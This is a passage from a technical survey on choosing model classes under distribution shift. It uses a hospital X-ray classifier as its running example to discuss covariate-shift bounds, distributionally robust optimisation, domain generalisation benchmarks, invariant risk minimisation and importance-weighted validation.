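The risk, unlike the excess risk, still stays within the limit. The one-boundary rule is wrong for 1% of hospital A's patients, so the limit is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Adding rules with two boundaries to the hierarchy restores the original inequality, because the one-boundary rule then has a source excess risk of 0.01 and SRM stops selecting it once the sample is large enough. This is a reason to use a hierarchy that extends to rich classes, even if SRM ends up selecting a small one.

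The bound also fails when hospital B's patients have scores that never occur at A, since the ratio is then infinite. *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes for its regression setting that if source and target inputs don't overlap at all, the error of predictions from source data alone stays above a constant, however large the sample. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) excludes this case by its main assumption, absolute continuity, which means anything impossible in the source is also impossible in the target. But *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) warns that a shift in the inputs may remove the overlap, and that existing theory can't rigorously measure a change in the labelling rule on real data.

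A finite ratio can still be too large to give a useful guarantee. If an input consists of 100 independent measurements, each with a ratio of up to 1.1, the ratio for the whole input can reach $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios* (2024) raises the same concern about very large ratios, but also studies cases where transfer succeeds despite them.

A correct parametric model can make the ratio irrelevant. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study models that specify the probability of each label given the input, and assume that the true probabilities belong to the model class. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the source labels most probable, then has a target excess risk of order

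$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_Q\,\mathcal I_P^{-1})}{n_P},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. The Fisher information matrices $\mathcal I_P$ and $\mathcal I_Q$ measure how sharply source and target inputs would pin down each parameter, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

For example, a linear regression might use 20 uncorrelated, normally distributed measurements, one of which has four times as much variance at hospital B as at hospital A. The density ratio has no upper limit, because the more extreme a value of that measurement is, the more common it is at B relative to A. But the trace rises only from 20 to 23, so hospital A needs about 15% more cases for the same target loss. The result requires a sample larger than a threshold that depends on the number of parameters, so it doesn't apply to the earlier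 regressions with more inputs than patients. If the model is wrong, maximum likelihood is no longer optimal, and Ge and colleagues instead weight each source case by its density ratio, which requires information about the target's inputs.

### A smaller penalty for a larger ratio

SRM's target guarantee doesn't mean that its penalty is the best one for the target. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) bounds the target error of kernel ridge regression, which fits smooth curves by penalising rough ones. The bound has one term for the distortion that the penalty causes and another for the noise in the data. The distortion term is proportional to $\lambda r_{\max}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, because the curve may be most distorted where hospital B has most of its patients.

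As $r_{\max}$ grows, the best $\lambda$ shrinks. For the plotted family of curves, balancing the two parts makes the best $\lambda$ proportional to $r_{\max}^{-1/3}$ and the error bound proportional to $r_{\max}^{2/3}$. Compared with a limit of 1, a ratio limit of 8 therefore halves the penalty and quadruples the bound. Hospital A needs to know only the limit, not the ratio at each score. For models with a fixed, finite number of features, the recommended penalty doesn't depend on the ratio.

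Ma and colleagues also prove that knowing the smallest class that contains the true curve may not be enough. Without a shift, least squares within that class achieves the optimal rate. With a shift, it can be strictly worse than penalised regression, which in effect searches a substantially larger class. Least squares picks the curve in the small class that best fits the source data, and that curve can be far from the best one for the target.

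Lei, Hu and Lee (2021) show in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* that the form of the penalty should change too. Ordinary ridge regression shrinks coefficients most in directions where the source inputs vary little. Their estimator shrinks them most where the target inputs vary little, since errors there add little to target risk. When source and target vary along the same axes, it keeps a share $1-\lambda/\sqrt t$ of a coefficient whose direction has target variance $t$, or sets the coefficient to zero if this share is negative. With $\lambda=0.5$, it keeps 75% at a variance of 4, half at a variance of 1, and nothing at a variance of 1/4. Hospital A can't compute these shares without unlabelled X-rays from B.

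### Features that work at both hospitals

Bhattacharjee and colleagues drop the requirement that source and target inputs overlap. Instead, they assume that some way of summarising the inputs makes the two hospitals alike. The learner has a collection of feature maps, each of which turns an X-ray into a few numbers. At least one map has to meet three conditions:

- Preservation. The best rule based on the features has the same source risk as the best rule based on the whole X-ray, and a gap separates the feature values that call for different diagnoses.
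- Closeness. Every target case has features near those of some source case, at less than half the width of the gap.
- Agreement. Source and target cases whose features lie within half a gap of each other have the same best diagnosis.

This adapts the assumption behind invariant risk minimisation, a method for training on several sources. If the learner knew which map met all three conditions, it could diagnose each target patient by a vote among the source patients with the most similar features. With enough source data, its target risk would get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

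The learner usually doesn't know the right map, and the available data determine which conditions it can test.

| Data | Conditions the learner can test | When these data are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled source cases | preservation | every map that passes also meets the other two conditions |
| Plus unlabelled target cases | preservation and closeness | every map that passes both also meets agreement |
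| Plus labelled target cases | all three | whenever some map in the collection meets all three |

The earlier example with points in a plane had one case for each row of the table. For X-rays, the two coordinates could be lung opacity, which predicts the diagnosis at both hospitals, and overall brightness. Brightness predicts the diagnosis at A only because A's sickest patients go to a portable scanner that produces darker images. If B uses its portable scanner for routine check-ups, its images can cover the same range of brightness as A's, and only labelled cases from B can show that brightness is misleading.

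Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the conditions in the first two rows of the table are close to necessary. Suppose a misleading map passes the source test, but a learner using only source data still succeeds at hospital B. Then there is another pair of hospitals, with a source almost identical to A, where some map meets all three conditions but this learner does badly. For arbitrarily large samples, its target risk exceeds the best possible by more than 1/4 with probability at least 1/4. When the learner also has unlabelled target cases, the corresponding construction changes only the diagnoses of patients unlike any at A.

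SRM's penalty doesn't help with this choice, because cut-offs on opacity and cut-offs on brightness have the same VC dimension. If both fit hospital A's cases perfectly, their totals of training error and penalty are equal. Enlarging the collection of maps may not help either, because a larger collection is more likely to include a map that works at both hospitals, but also more likely to include a misleading one that passes the source test.

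The number of labelled target cases needed to resolve the ambiguity depends mainly on the number and variety of maps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure this variety with a relative of the VC dimension, which is at most about 10 for the choice of one measurement out of 1,000. The number of target labels needed grows roughly in proportion to this measure, and only logarithmically with the size of the source sample. Their guarantees from source data alone hold for a large enough sample, but don't specify how large.

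### The worst target within a given distance

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the unknown target with a set of possible targets and minimises the highest risk in the set:

$$\min_h\ \sup_{Q'\in U_\eta} R_{Q'}(h),\qquad U_\eta=\{Q':\ D(Q'\,\|\,P)\le\eta\}.$$

The divergence $D$ measures how far $Q'$ is from $P$, and $\eta$ is the radius of the set. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) analyses divergences under which $Q'$ can only reweight cases that occur in the source. One of these is the chi-squared divergence, the average of $(r-1)^2$ under $P$, where $r$ is now the density ratio for inputs and labels together. If the real target belongs to the set, its risk can't exceed the worst-case risk. This bound doesn't assume covariate shift or require the hierarchy to contain the best classifier.

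The worst target puts as much weight as it can on the cases that $h$ gets wrong. For the chi-squared divergence, a short calculation gives

$$\sup_{Q'\in U_\eta}R_{Q'}(h)=R_P(h)+\sqrt{\eta\,R_P(h)\,\big(1-R_P(h)\big)},$$

as long as the sum is at most 1. The square root acts as a penalty, but it depends on the rule's own error rate, whereas SRM's penalty depends on the class. It therefore can't replace SRM's penalty. A rule that fits the training sample perfectly has no mistakes to reweight, so its robust penalty on the sample is zero, however complex its class.

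The three fitted rules from the earlier worked example show what the method can and can't do. We treat the shares in hospital A's sample as its true distribution and assume that hospital B differs only in how common the four kinds of case are. The chi-squared divergence of B from A is then about 0.68, so a radius of 0.7 includes B.

| Boundaries allowed | Source risk | Worst-case risk at $\eta=0.7$ | Risk at hospital B |
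|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 79 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

All the bounds hold, and the last one is nearly exact. Hospital A can also combine the method with SRM, which turns the 95% bound of 0.238 on the 19-boundary rule's source risk into a bound of 0.59 on its target risk. But ranking the rules by worst-case risk gives the same order as ranking them by source risk, so the robust criterion selects the 79-boundary rule, as source validation would.

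Hu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When error means the share of wrong labels, worst-case risk ranks models exactly as source risk does, as long as the worst-case risk is below 1. Tuning a hyperparameter on worst-case risk therefore selects the same value as ordinary source validation. In practice, training minimises a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss. Minimising the worst-case risk is then equivalent to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives more weight to badly misclassified cases. This can change the fitted model, but it also makes training more sensitive to outliers.

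The method is too pessimistic here because the set allows any reweighting of individual cases. Hu and colleagues restrict the set with structural assumptions about the shift, and the choice of class then depends on which targets the set includes. In the worked example, if medical knowledge limits the possible targets to hospitals A and B, the worst-case risks are 0.20, 0.32 and 0.30, and the 4-boundary rule has the lowest. If the possible targets are A and the earlier hospital C, the risks are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.08, and the 79-boundary rule has the lowest.

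Source data can't set the radius, because the radius has to cover the distance to a distribution that generated none of those data. Some versions of the method use a radius that hospital A can calculate, but Hu and colleagues point out that those versions protect against chance fluctuations in the training sample, and their radius shrinks as the sample grows. For example, a radius of $4/n_P$ is 0.0004 with 10,000 cases, about 1,700 times too small to include hospital B. Unlabelled X-rays from B could show that a radius is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the diagnoses may differ as well.

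### Mechanisms that stay the same

Causal assumptions specify which parts of the process that generates the data are the same in source and target. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, give an example with three inputs and a label, all digits from 0 to 9:

$$Y=\begin{cases}X_1-X_2+U \pmod{10} & \text{in the source,}\\ X_3-X_2+U \pmod{10} & \text{in the target.}\end{cases}$$

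The noise $U$ is 0 with probability 0.91 and takes each of its other values with probability 0.01. For example, the label could depend on the difference between a current reading and a baseline, and the two hospitals could store the current reading in different columns.

Suppose the three inputs are independent and all digits are equally likely. A model that predicts $X_1-X_2$ has a source risk of 0.09, the lowest possible, but a target risk of 0.90, no better than guessing. The inputs have the same distribution in the source and target, so their density ratio is 1, but the covariate shift assumption fails because the labelling rule has changed. Selecting a subset of the inputs doesn't help either, because no subset that is useful for prediction has the same relation to the label in both.

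A learner that knows the causal structure can still solve the problem without target data. It learns from the source how the label depends on $X_1$ and $X_2$, then uses $X_3$ in place of $X_1$ on the target, which lowers the target risk to 0.09. The learner must know which inputs determine the label in each domain and in what order, and that the subtraction and the noise are the same in both.

The same knowledge narrows the model class. If the label and each input can take ten values, a table of label probabilities has 1,000 entries for two inputs and 10,000 for three. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim prove a bound on the excess target risk that grows with the size of this table and shrinks in proportion to $1/n_P$. They assume that every combination of values has a positive probability and that no hidden variable affects more than one observed variable.

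They also extend the idea to targets whose complete labelling rule doesn't occur in the source, though its parts do. For example, a source might contain separate mechanisms for the larger of two numbers, the smaller, and the difference. Repeating these three steps gives the greatest common divisor, so a learner that has the target's rule for combining them can predict the greatest common divisor without having seen it as a label.

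Source data can show how the label depends on the inputs at hospital A, but not whether it depends on them in the same way at hospital B. If the mechanism behind the label differs, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's bound depends only on the number of labelled target cases, so a larger sample from hospital A doesn't improve it.

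## What do several source distributions add?

With several source distributions, researchers can treat the hospitals as a sample from a larger population of hospitals. SRM can then bound the average target risk over that population, but not the risk at hospital B in particular. The bound depends on the number of hospitals as well as the number of patients, so five hospitals are too few, however many patients each one has.

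### Hospitals as a sample

Domain generalisation means training on several source distributions, or domains, and using the model on a new one that supplied no data. The usual theory, as in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, assumes a meta-distribution $\mathcal M$, which is a distribution over domains. The sources $P_1,\dots,P_m$ and the target $Q$ are all independent draws from it. If $m$ hospitals each send $n$ labelled cases, the aim is a low average risk at a new hospital from the same population:

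$$R_{\mathcal M}(h)=\mathbb E_{Q\sim\mathcal M}\,[R_Q(h)].$$

The SRM proof swaps training cases with future cases, a step that failed for a single source. A meta-distribution restores this step because we can swap an entire source hospital, including its patients and its way of diagnosing them, with a future hospital.

The assumption that the target is drawn from the same population as the sources is strong. If all five sources are university hospitals and hospital B is a rural clinic, B is probably not from that population, and we can't tell this from the five hospitals' data.

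### A penalty for the number of hospitals

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, revised in 2024, bound the gap between the average training error $\hat R(h)$ and $R_{\mathcal M}(h)$. Their bound uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the errors of rules in a class can match random signs. In expectation over the hospitals and their patients,

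$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\big(R_{\mathcal M}(h)-\hat R(h)\big)\Big]\;\le\;\underbrace{2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{mn}(H)}_{\text{patients}}+\underbrace{2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{m}(H)}_{\text{hospitals}} .$$

The first term limits overfitting to the $mn$ patients. For a class with VC dimension $d$, it is of order $\sqrt{d/(mn)}$. The second term limits overfitting to the $m$ hospitals and can be as large as order $\sqrt{d/m}$, regardless of the number of patients per hospital.

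With a VC dimension of 20 and five hospitals, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is 2, which is useless as a bound because an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 2,000 hospitals. With one hospital, the second term equals the difference between the highest and lowest source risk in the class. If the class contains a perfect rule and its opposite, that difference is 1 and the bound is uninformative.

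Gouk and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case under covariate shift, no learning method can improve on these rates. One population in their proof consists of hospitals that each see only one kind of patient. A second patient from the same hospital adds no information, so $m$ hospitals provide only as much information as $m$ cases. Plain training, which pools all the cases and minimises training error, already achieves the best possible rate.

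An SRM rule for this setting needs a penalty of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. The following table uses the three classes from the earlier worked example but assumes the 10,000 cases come from 100 hospitals with 100 patients each. It leaves out the patient-level penalties, which are smaller and don't change which class the rule selects.

| Boundaries allowed | Training error | Hospital-level penalty | Total |
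|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 19 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 79 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

SRM now selects the 4-boundary class, whereas it selected the 19-boundary class when all the cases came from one distribution. With these penalties, SRM would need more than 600 hospitals to select the 19-boundary class. Gouk and colleagues accordingly recommend heavy regularisation when covariate shift is all that is known about the domains. That advice protects against the worst population, but some targets in the earlier ridge regression examples needed a smaller penalty than the source.

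A low average risk gives hospital B only a weak guarantee. If $R_{\mathcal M}(h)$ is at most 0.05, at most one hospital in ten can have a risk of 0.5 or more, but B may be among them. SRM also selects a class that is a compromise for the whole population, so a different class may suit B better.

### When fewer hospitals are enough

The hospital-level term can be much smaller if the hospitals are alike. Gouk and colleagues show that if the risk of every rule in the class differs by at most $\tau$ between any two hospitals in the population, $\tau$ can replace the hospital-level term, even with one source.

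The choice of model class can make $\tau$ small. In one experiment, each domain placed handwritten digits at a different position on a larger grid and rotated a random share of them by an angle specific to that domain. A convolutional network that ignored position needed very few training domains when rotations were rare. A fully connected network, which has no such built-in invariance, needed many more, although the total number of training images was the same. The bound requires every model in the class to have the invariance. It doesn't apply if researchers use the training data to pick out the models that look invariant.

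One hospital can also be enough if the density ratios between hospitals are bounded and the class contains the true labelling rule, much as in the previous section.

### The missing confidence term

Hospital A wants a bound that holds with high probability, not just on average. Gouk and colleagues give one, which Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, quote as the existing result. In the notation used here, it is

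$$R_{\mathcal M}(h)\le\hat R(h)+2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_{mn}(H)+\frac2n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}{}^{\,j}_{m}(H)+5\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2mn}} .$$

The hats mark complexities that can be computed from the data. The first complexity term again covers all the patients. The sum accounts for the hospitals. It runs over patients, and its $j$-th entry uses only the $j$-th patient from each of the $m$ hospitals, so the entry is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$. Averaging $n$ such entries doesn't reduce this. (Wang and colleagues print the sum over hospitals instead of patients and label it "per-domain complexity", which hides that it shrinks as the number of domains grows.) The last term allows for an unlucky sample.

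A simple check, not a published correction, shows that this last term is too small. Suppose a fixed rule diagnoses every patient correctly at half of all hospitals and every patient incorrectly at the other half, so its average risk is 0.5. If the class contains only this rule, both complexity terms are close to zero in a large sample. With one source hospital, the training error has a 50% chance of being zero, in which case the bound falls towards zero as the hospital adds patients, even though the average risk is still 0.5. The bound in expectation is unaffected because the overestimates and underestimates cancel.

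Even for one fixed rule, the confidence term has to depend on the number of hospitals, $m$. A standard term is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$. With $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.55 for five hospitals and falls to 0.1 at about 150.

Wang and colleagues add a separate term for the choice of hospitals. Their bound contains a complexity term for the hospitals, another for the patients within each hospital, and two confidence terms, of order

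$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\,\ln(2/\delta)}{m\,K}} .$$

$C$ and $K$ describe the representation space, which holds the features the network computes from each X-ray. $C-1$ is the largest chi-squared divergence of any hospital's feature distribution from the average distribution, so it is small when the features are distributed similarly at every hospital. $K$ is a positive lower bound on the curvature of the space, where a small sphere is more curved than a large one.

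The theorem assumes covariate shift and a particular link between differences in risk and distances between hospitals' distributions. The proof bounds the change one hospital can make to the average by $2\sqrt{2(C-1)/K}/m$. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the change is already at most $1/m$. The theorem's geometry therefore improves on the standard allowance only in the narrow range where $(C-1)/K$ is below 1/8. For comparison, the divergence of hospital B from hospital A in the earlier example was 0.68.

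Wang and colleagues also trained image classifiers on one, two, three and six source domains. The gap between target error and training error usually narrowed as the number of domains grew, with two exceptions among the targets. The experiment is only a rough test of the theory. The researchers created the six-domain version by mixing image statistics from pairs of real domains, so its domains weren't independent draws. The gap can also narrow because training error rises, even if target error doesn't fall.

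### Leave-one-domain-out validation

Researchers can avoid these bounds by measuring how well each class works at a hospital that it hasn't seen. Leave-one-domain-out validation does this as follows:

1. Choose a model class, or a setting such as the strength of a penalty.
2. Train a model on all the source hospitals except one.
3. Measure its error at the hospital left out.
4. Repeat this for every source hospital and average the errors.
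5. Do the same for every candidate class, and select the one with the lowest average.
6. Retrain the selected class on all the source hospitals.

Ordinary source validation instead keeps back some patients from every hospital and pools them. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented example with hospital A and two others, D and E:

| Class | Pooled validation error | Error with A left out | Error with D left out | Error with E left out | Average |
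|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Pooled validation favours the large class because every hospital in the validation data also supplied training data. Leaving out a hospital shows that the large class can fail badly on a new one. The small class is the better choice for an average new hospital, but the large class would have been better for hospital B if B resembles A or D.

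The average is also noisy when there are few hospitals. Suppose one class is better by 0.02 on average, and its advantage at each hospital is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The method then picks the worse class about a third of the time with five hospitals and about 2% of the time with 100.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a collection of datasets and methods for testing domain generalisation. Their first version, from 2020, compared nine training methods on seven image datasets. They hid one domain at a time as the target and trained 45,900 networks in total. Each method got 20 random choices of hyperparameters, and three criteria selected among the resulting models:

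- accuracy on pooled validation data from the source domains
- average accuracy in leave-one-domain-out validation
- accuracy on validation data from the target, which the researchers called an oracle because a real user would not have these data

Plain training achieved these target accuracies:

| Selection criterion | Average over seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Average over the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
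| Pooled source validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| Target validation | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

Selecting models on target data scored 1.9 points higher than selecting them on pooled source validation data, and 5.1 points higher than selecting them by leaving out domains. The true advantage of having target data could be larger, because selection on the target was limited to 20 fully trained models, whereas the other criteria also allowed models from earlier in training. No method beat plain training by more than one point on average under any of the three criteria.

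Colored MNIST accounts for most of the loss from leave-one-domain-out validation. Its task is to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Hiding one domain as the target leaves two, so each leave-one-domain-out model trains on one and is tested on the other. Sometimes colour has opposite meanings in those two domains. The model's score is therefore a poor predictor of how a model trained on both would perform.

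### What has changed since DomainBed

The benchmarks still contain few domains. The three datasets that Wang and colleagues used in 2026 have four domains each, so holding one out for testing leaves three real sources. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues criticise many benchmark targets for containing no harmful change in a spurious feature. This criticism also applies to tests of selection methods.

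Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, ask why plain training does so well with so few domains. They argue that large differences between the sources push it towards rules that work everywhere. On Colored MNIST, they kept the domain in which colour agreed with the label 90% of the time. When they replaced the 80% domain with a 50% one, performance on the reversed target improved.

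In the original pair, colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pooled training images, while digit shape does so for only 75%. A model that minimises training error therefore follows colour when the two conflict, and gets about 10% accuracy on the reversed target. In the new pair, colour is correct for only 70% of the pooled images, so the model does better by following shape, which gives 75% accuracy on any domain.

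However, this effect depends on how unreliable colour is in the pooled data, not on how much its reliability varies between domains. Two identical domains in which colour is right 70% of the time would have the same effect. The same is true of Zheng and Teng's regression example, which has one input that causes the outcome and another that is a noisy effect of it. If the noise in the outcome has variance 1 and the effect's noise has an average variance of $\bar c$ across the sources, least squares gives the effect a weight of $1/(1+\bar c)$. The weight is 1/3 when the variances are 1, 2 and 3, and about 0.06 when they run from 1 to 30. If there were no shift between the sources and each had a variance of 15.5, the weight would also be about 0.06.

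Their general theorems don't settle the matter either, because they can't be right as stated. They imply that nearly every error is small for any estimate, once there are many domains and the limit on how far the domains differ is large enough. A rule that reverses every correct label would be a counterexample.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to make use of disagreements between sources directly. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is the best one at every source hospital. If $\Phi$ computes the features and $w$ is the classifier that uses them, the objective is

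$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}R_{P_e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}R_{P_e}(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e .$$

On Colored MNIST, digit shape meets this condition, but colour fails it because the best way to use colour differs between domains. In practice, training replaces the condition with a penalty on how much adjusting the classifier could improve it on each domain, and the user has to choose the strength of that penalty.

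With one source hospital, the condition adds nothing to ordinary training. With a few, misleading features can still meet it. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each X-ray has an opacity score whose average is $y$ at every hospital. It also has two misleading measurements, whose averages differ between hospitals:

| | First measurement | Second measurement | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
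| Source hospital D | $2y$ | $y$ | $3y$ |
| Source hospital E | $y$ | $2y$ | $3y$ |
| Target hospital B | $-y$ | $-y$ | $-2y$ |

All three inputs have independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. Each misleading measurement on its own fails the IRM condition, but their sum has the same relation to the label at both sources. IRM therefore uses the sum together with opacity, and the resulting classifier is wrong about 1% of the time at D and E but about 80% of the time at B. A classifier that used opacity alone would be wrong about 16% of the time everywhere.

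A third source hospital where both averages are $y$ would expose the problem, because the sum's average there is $2y$ and no other weighted sum of the two measurements has the same average at all three hospitals. In general, for features of this kind, $k$ misleading measurements can combine into one that appears invariant unless there are more than $k$ sources, and an X-ray could easily contain hundreds of misleading measurements.

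The strength of IRM's penalty also requires a selection rule, which brings back the original problem. In DomainBed's tests on Colored MNIST, averaged over the three possible targets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found:

| Selection criterion | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Target validation | 58.5% | 70.2% |

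IRM came fairly close to the 75% accuracy possible from digit shape alone, but only when the researchers tuned it on target data. When the reversed domain is the target, a model that ignores colour is less accurate on the source domains than one that uses it, so choosing the penalty by validation on pooled source data tends to select one too weak to stop the model using colour.

### Adding discrepancy to the validation score

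Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, propose to change the selection rule itself. Instead of validation error alone, they select the model with the lowest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{validation loss}\;+\;\alpha\times\text{discrepancy between the source domains},$$

with $\alpha=0.2$. The discrepancy measures how differently the model's features are distributed in the different domains. They also exclude the models with the very lowest validation losses, along with the worse half.

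Their justification is a theorem about the smallest discrepancy between source and target that any features can achieve when the source risk is at most $\Delta$. They prove that this minimum can't rise as $\Delta$ grows. But it doesn't have to fall. If source and target are identical, the minimum is zero for every achievable $\Delta$, so there is no trade-off. The theorem is also about the discrepancy from the unseen target, whereas the validation score uses the discrepancy between the sources.

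In the example with the two misleading measurements, suppose hospitals D and E have the same share of ill patients. The sum and the opacity score then each have the same distribution at both hospitals. The discrepancy is zero with or without the sum, but including the sum lowers the validation loss. The classifier that uses the sum therefore gets the better new score, even though it is wrong about 80% of the time at B. Like any score calculated from source data alone, the new score ranks the models the same way whatever the target is.

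Lyu and colleagues tested their score on 12 training methods, each with its usual selection rule and with the new one:

| Dataset | Methods that improved | Average accuracy, usual rule | Average accuracy, new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 7 of 12 | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 8 of 12 | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Colored MNIST, reversed target | 9 of 12 | 10.2% | 11.4% |

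On PACS, the losses outweighed the gains, so the average fell. On Colored MNIST, the best result was 15.6%, below the 50% that random guessing would give. The researchers found that values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3 worked about equally well, but they expect the best value to vary between datasets and leave open how to choose it. Choosing it by target accuracy would require labelled target cases.

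## How much target data is needed to choose a class?

A few dozen labelled target cases can be enough to choose between models with widely different target risks. About 1,200 are enough to estimate ten models' risks to within 0.05. Unlabelled target inputs can also guide the choice, but only under covariate shift, and they are a poor guide if the target's typical cases are rare in the source. In what follows, hospital A trains one model per class on its own cases, so choosing a model for hospital B also chooses a class.

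### Weighting the source cases

Suppose hospital B sends X-rays without diagnoses. The density ratio $r(x)$ is again how many times as common the score $x$ is at B as at A. Under covariate shift, patients with the same score have the same chance of pneumonia at both hospitals, so $r(x)$ is also the ratio for a score and a diagnosis together. If every score that occurs at B also occurs at A, any fixed rule $h$ satisfies

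$$R_Q(h)=\mathbb E_Q\big[\mathbf 1\{h(x)\neq y\}\big]=\mathbb E_P\big[r(x)\,\mathbf 1\{h(x)\neq y\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the rule is wrong and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is an average over hospital A's patients, so A can estimate it by counting each mistake $r(x)$ times. This is called importance weighting. Importance-weighted validation applies it to source cases kept out of training and selects the model with the lowest weighted error.

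The method can solve the earlier problem, in which hospitals B and C needed different rules although hospital A's sample was the same for both. If the scores within each kind of case have the same distribution at all three hospitals, one weight per kind is enough.

| Kind of case | Share at A | Weight for B | Weight for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 4-boundary rule is right | 8% | 3.75 | 0.63 |
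| Only the 79-boundary rule is right | 3% | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Only the 4-boundary rule is wrong | 17% | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| All three rules are right | 72% | 0.83 | 0.90 |

With the weights for B, the 4-boundary rule has a weighted error of $0.03\times0.67+0.17\times0.47=0.10$, which is its true risk at B. The other two rules have weighted errors of 0.32 and 0.30. With the weights for C, the three weighted errors are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. Hospital A would therefore send the 4-boundary rule to B and the 79-boundary rule to C, using the same labelled cases for both decisions.

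In practice, A has to estimate the weights. It can train a classifier to tell the two hospitals' X-rays apart. If the classifier gives an X-ray a probability $g(x)$ of coming from B, then

$$r(x)=\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}\times\frac{\text{number of X-rays from A}}{\text{number of X-rays from B}}.$$

With 10,000 X-rays from A and 1,000 from B, an X-ray with a 0.2 probability of coming from B gets a weight of 2.5. Errors in these probabilities cause errors in the estimated risk. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, calls the density ratio "notoriously hard to estimate in high dimensions", and X-rays are high-dimensional.

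### When a few weights dominate

Even with perfect weights, the estimate can be useless. Suppose 0.1% of hospital A's patients score above 0.99, but 20% of hospital B's patients do. Each patient at A who scores above 0.99 then has a weight of 200, and every other patient at A has a weight of about 0.8.

Hospital A wants to compare two models. The first is wrong for 5% of ordinary patients and 40% of those above 0.99, so its target risk is 0.12. The second is wrong for 10% of both groups, so its target risk is 0.10. Among 2,000 validation cases, the hospital can expect only two patients above 0.99. If a model misdiagnoses one of them, its estimated risk rises by $200/2000=0.10$.

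| Patients above 0.99 that the first model gets wrong | Probability | Its estimated target risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.24 |
| 3 or more | 5% | 0.34 or more |

The first model's estimates average 0.12, as they should, but the most common one is 0.04. The second model's estimate hardly ever falls much below 0.08, so A picks the worse model in at least 45% of samples. The first model's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.09, about the same as if A had tested it on 13 labelled cases from B. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 would take about 160,000 validation cases from A.

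A common remedy is to cap the weights. With a cap of 10, the two estimates are stable, at about 0.04 and 0.08 in almost every sample, but they rank the models in the wrong order.

If the density ratio never exceeds some $r_{\max}$, the variance of the weighted error on $n$ validation cases is at most $r_{\max}R_Q(h)/n$. For a model with low target risk, $n$ source cases are therefore equivalent to at least roughly $n/r_{\max}$ labelled target cases for estimating that risk. With $r_{\max}=5$, the 2,000 validation cases would be equivalent to about 400 target cases.

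### When some source diagnoses are missing

Hospital A may not know the correct diagnosis for all of its own patients. Suppose a CT scan settles the diagnosis, and doctors order one for 80% of patients with scores above 0.5 but only 10% of those below. The patients with known diagnoses then differ from A's patients as a whole, apart from any difference between hospitals A and B.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems at once. Let $D$ be 1 if a patient's diagnosis is known and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi(x)$ be the chance that it is known at score $x$. They show that

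$$R_Q(h)=\mathbb E_P\Big[r(x)\,\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{h(x)\neq y\}\Big].$$

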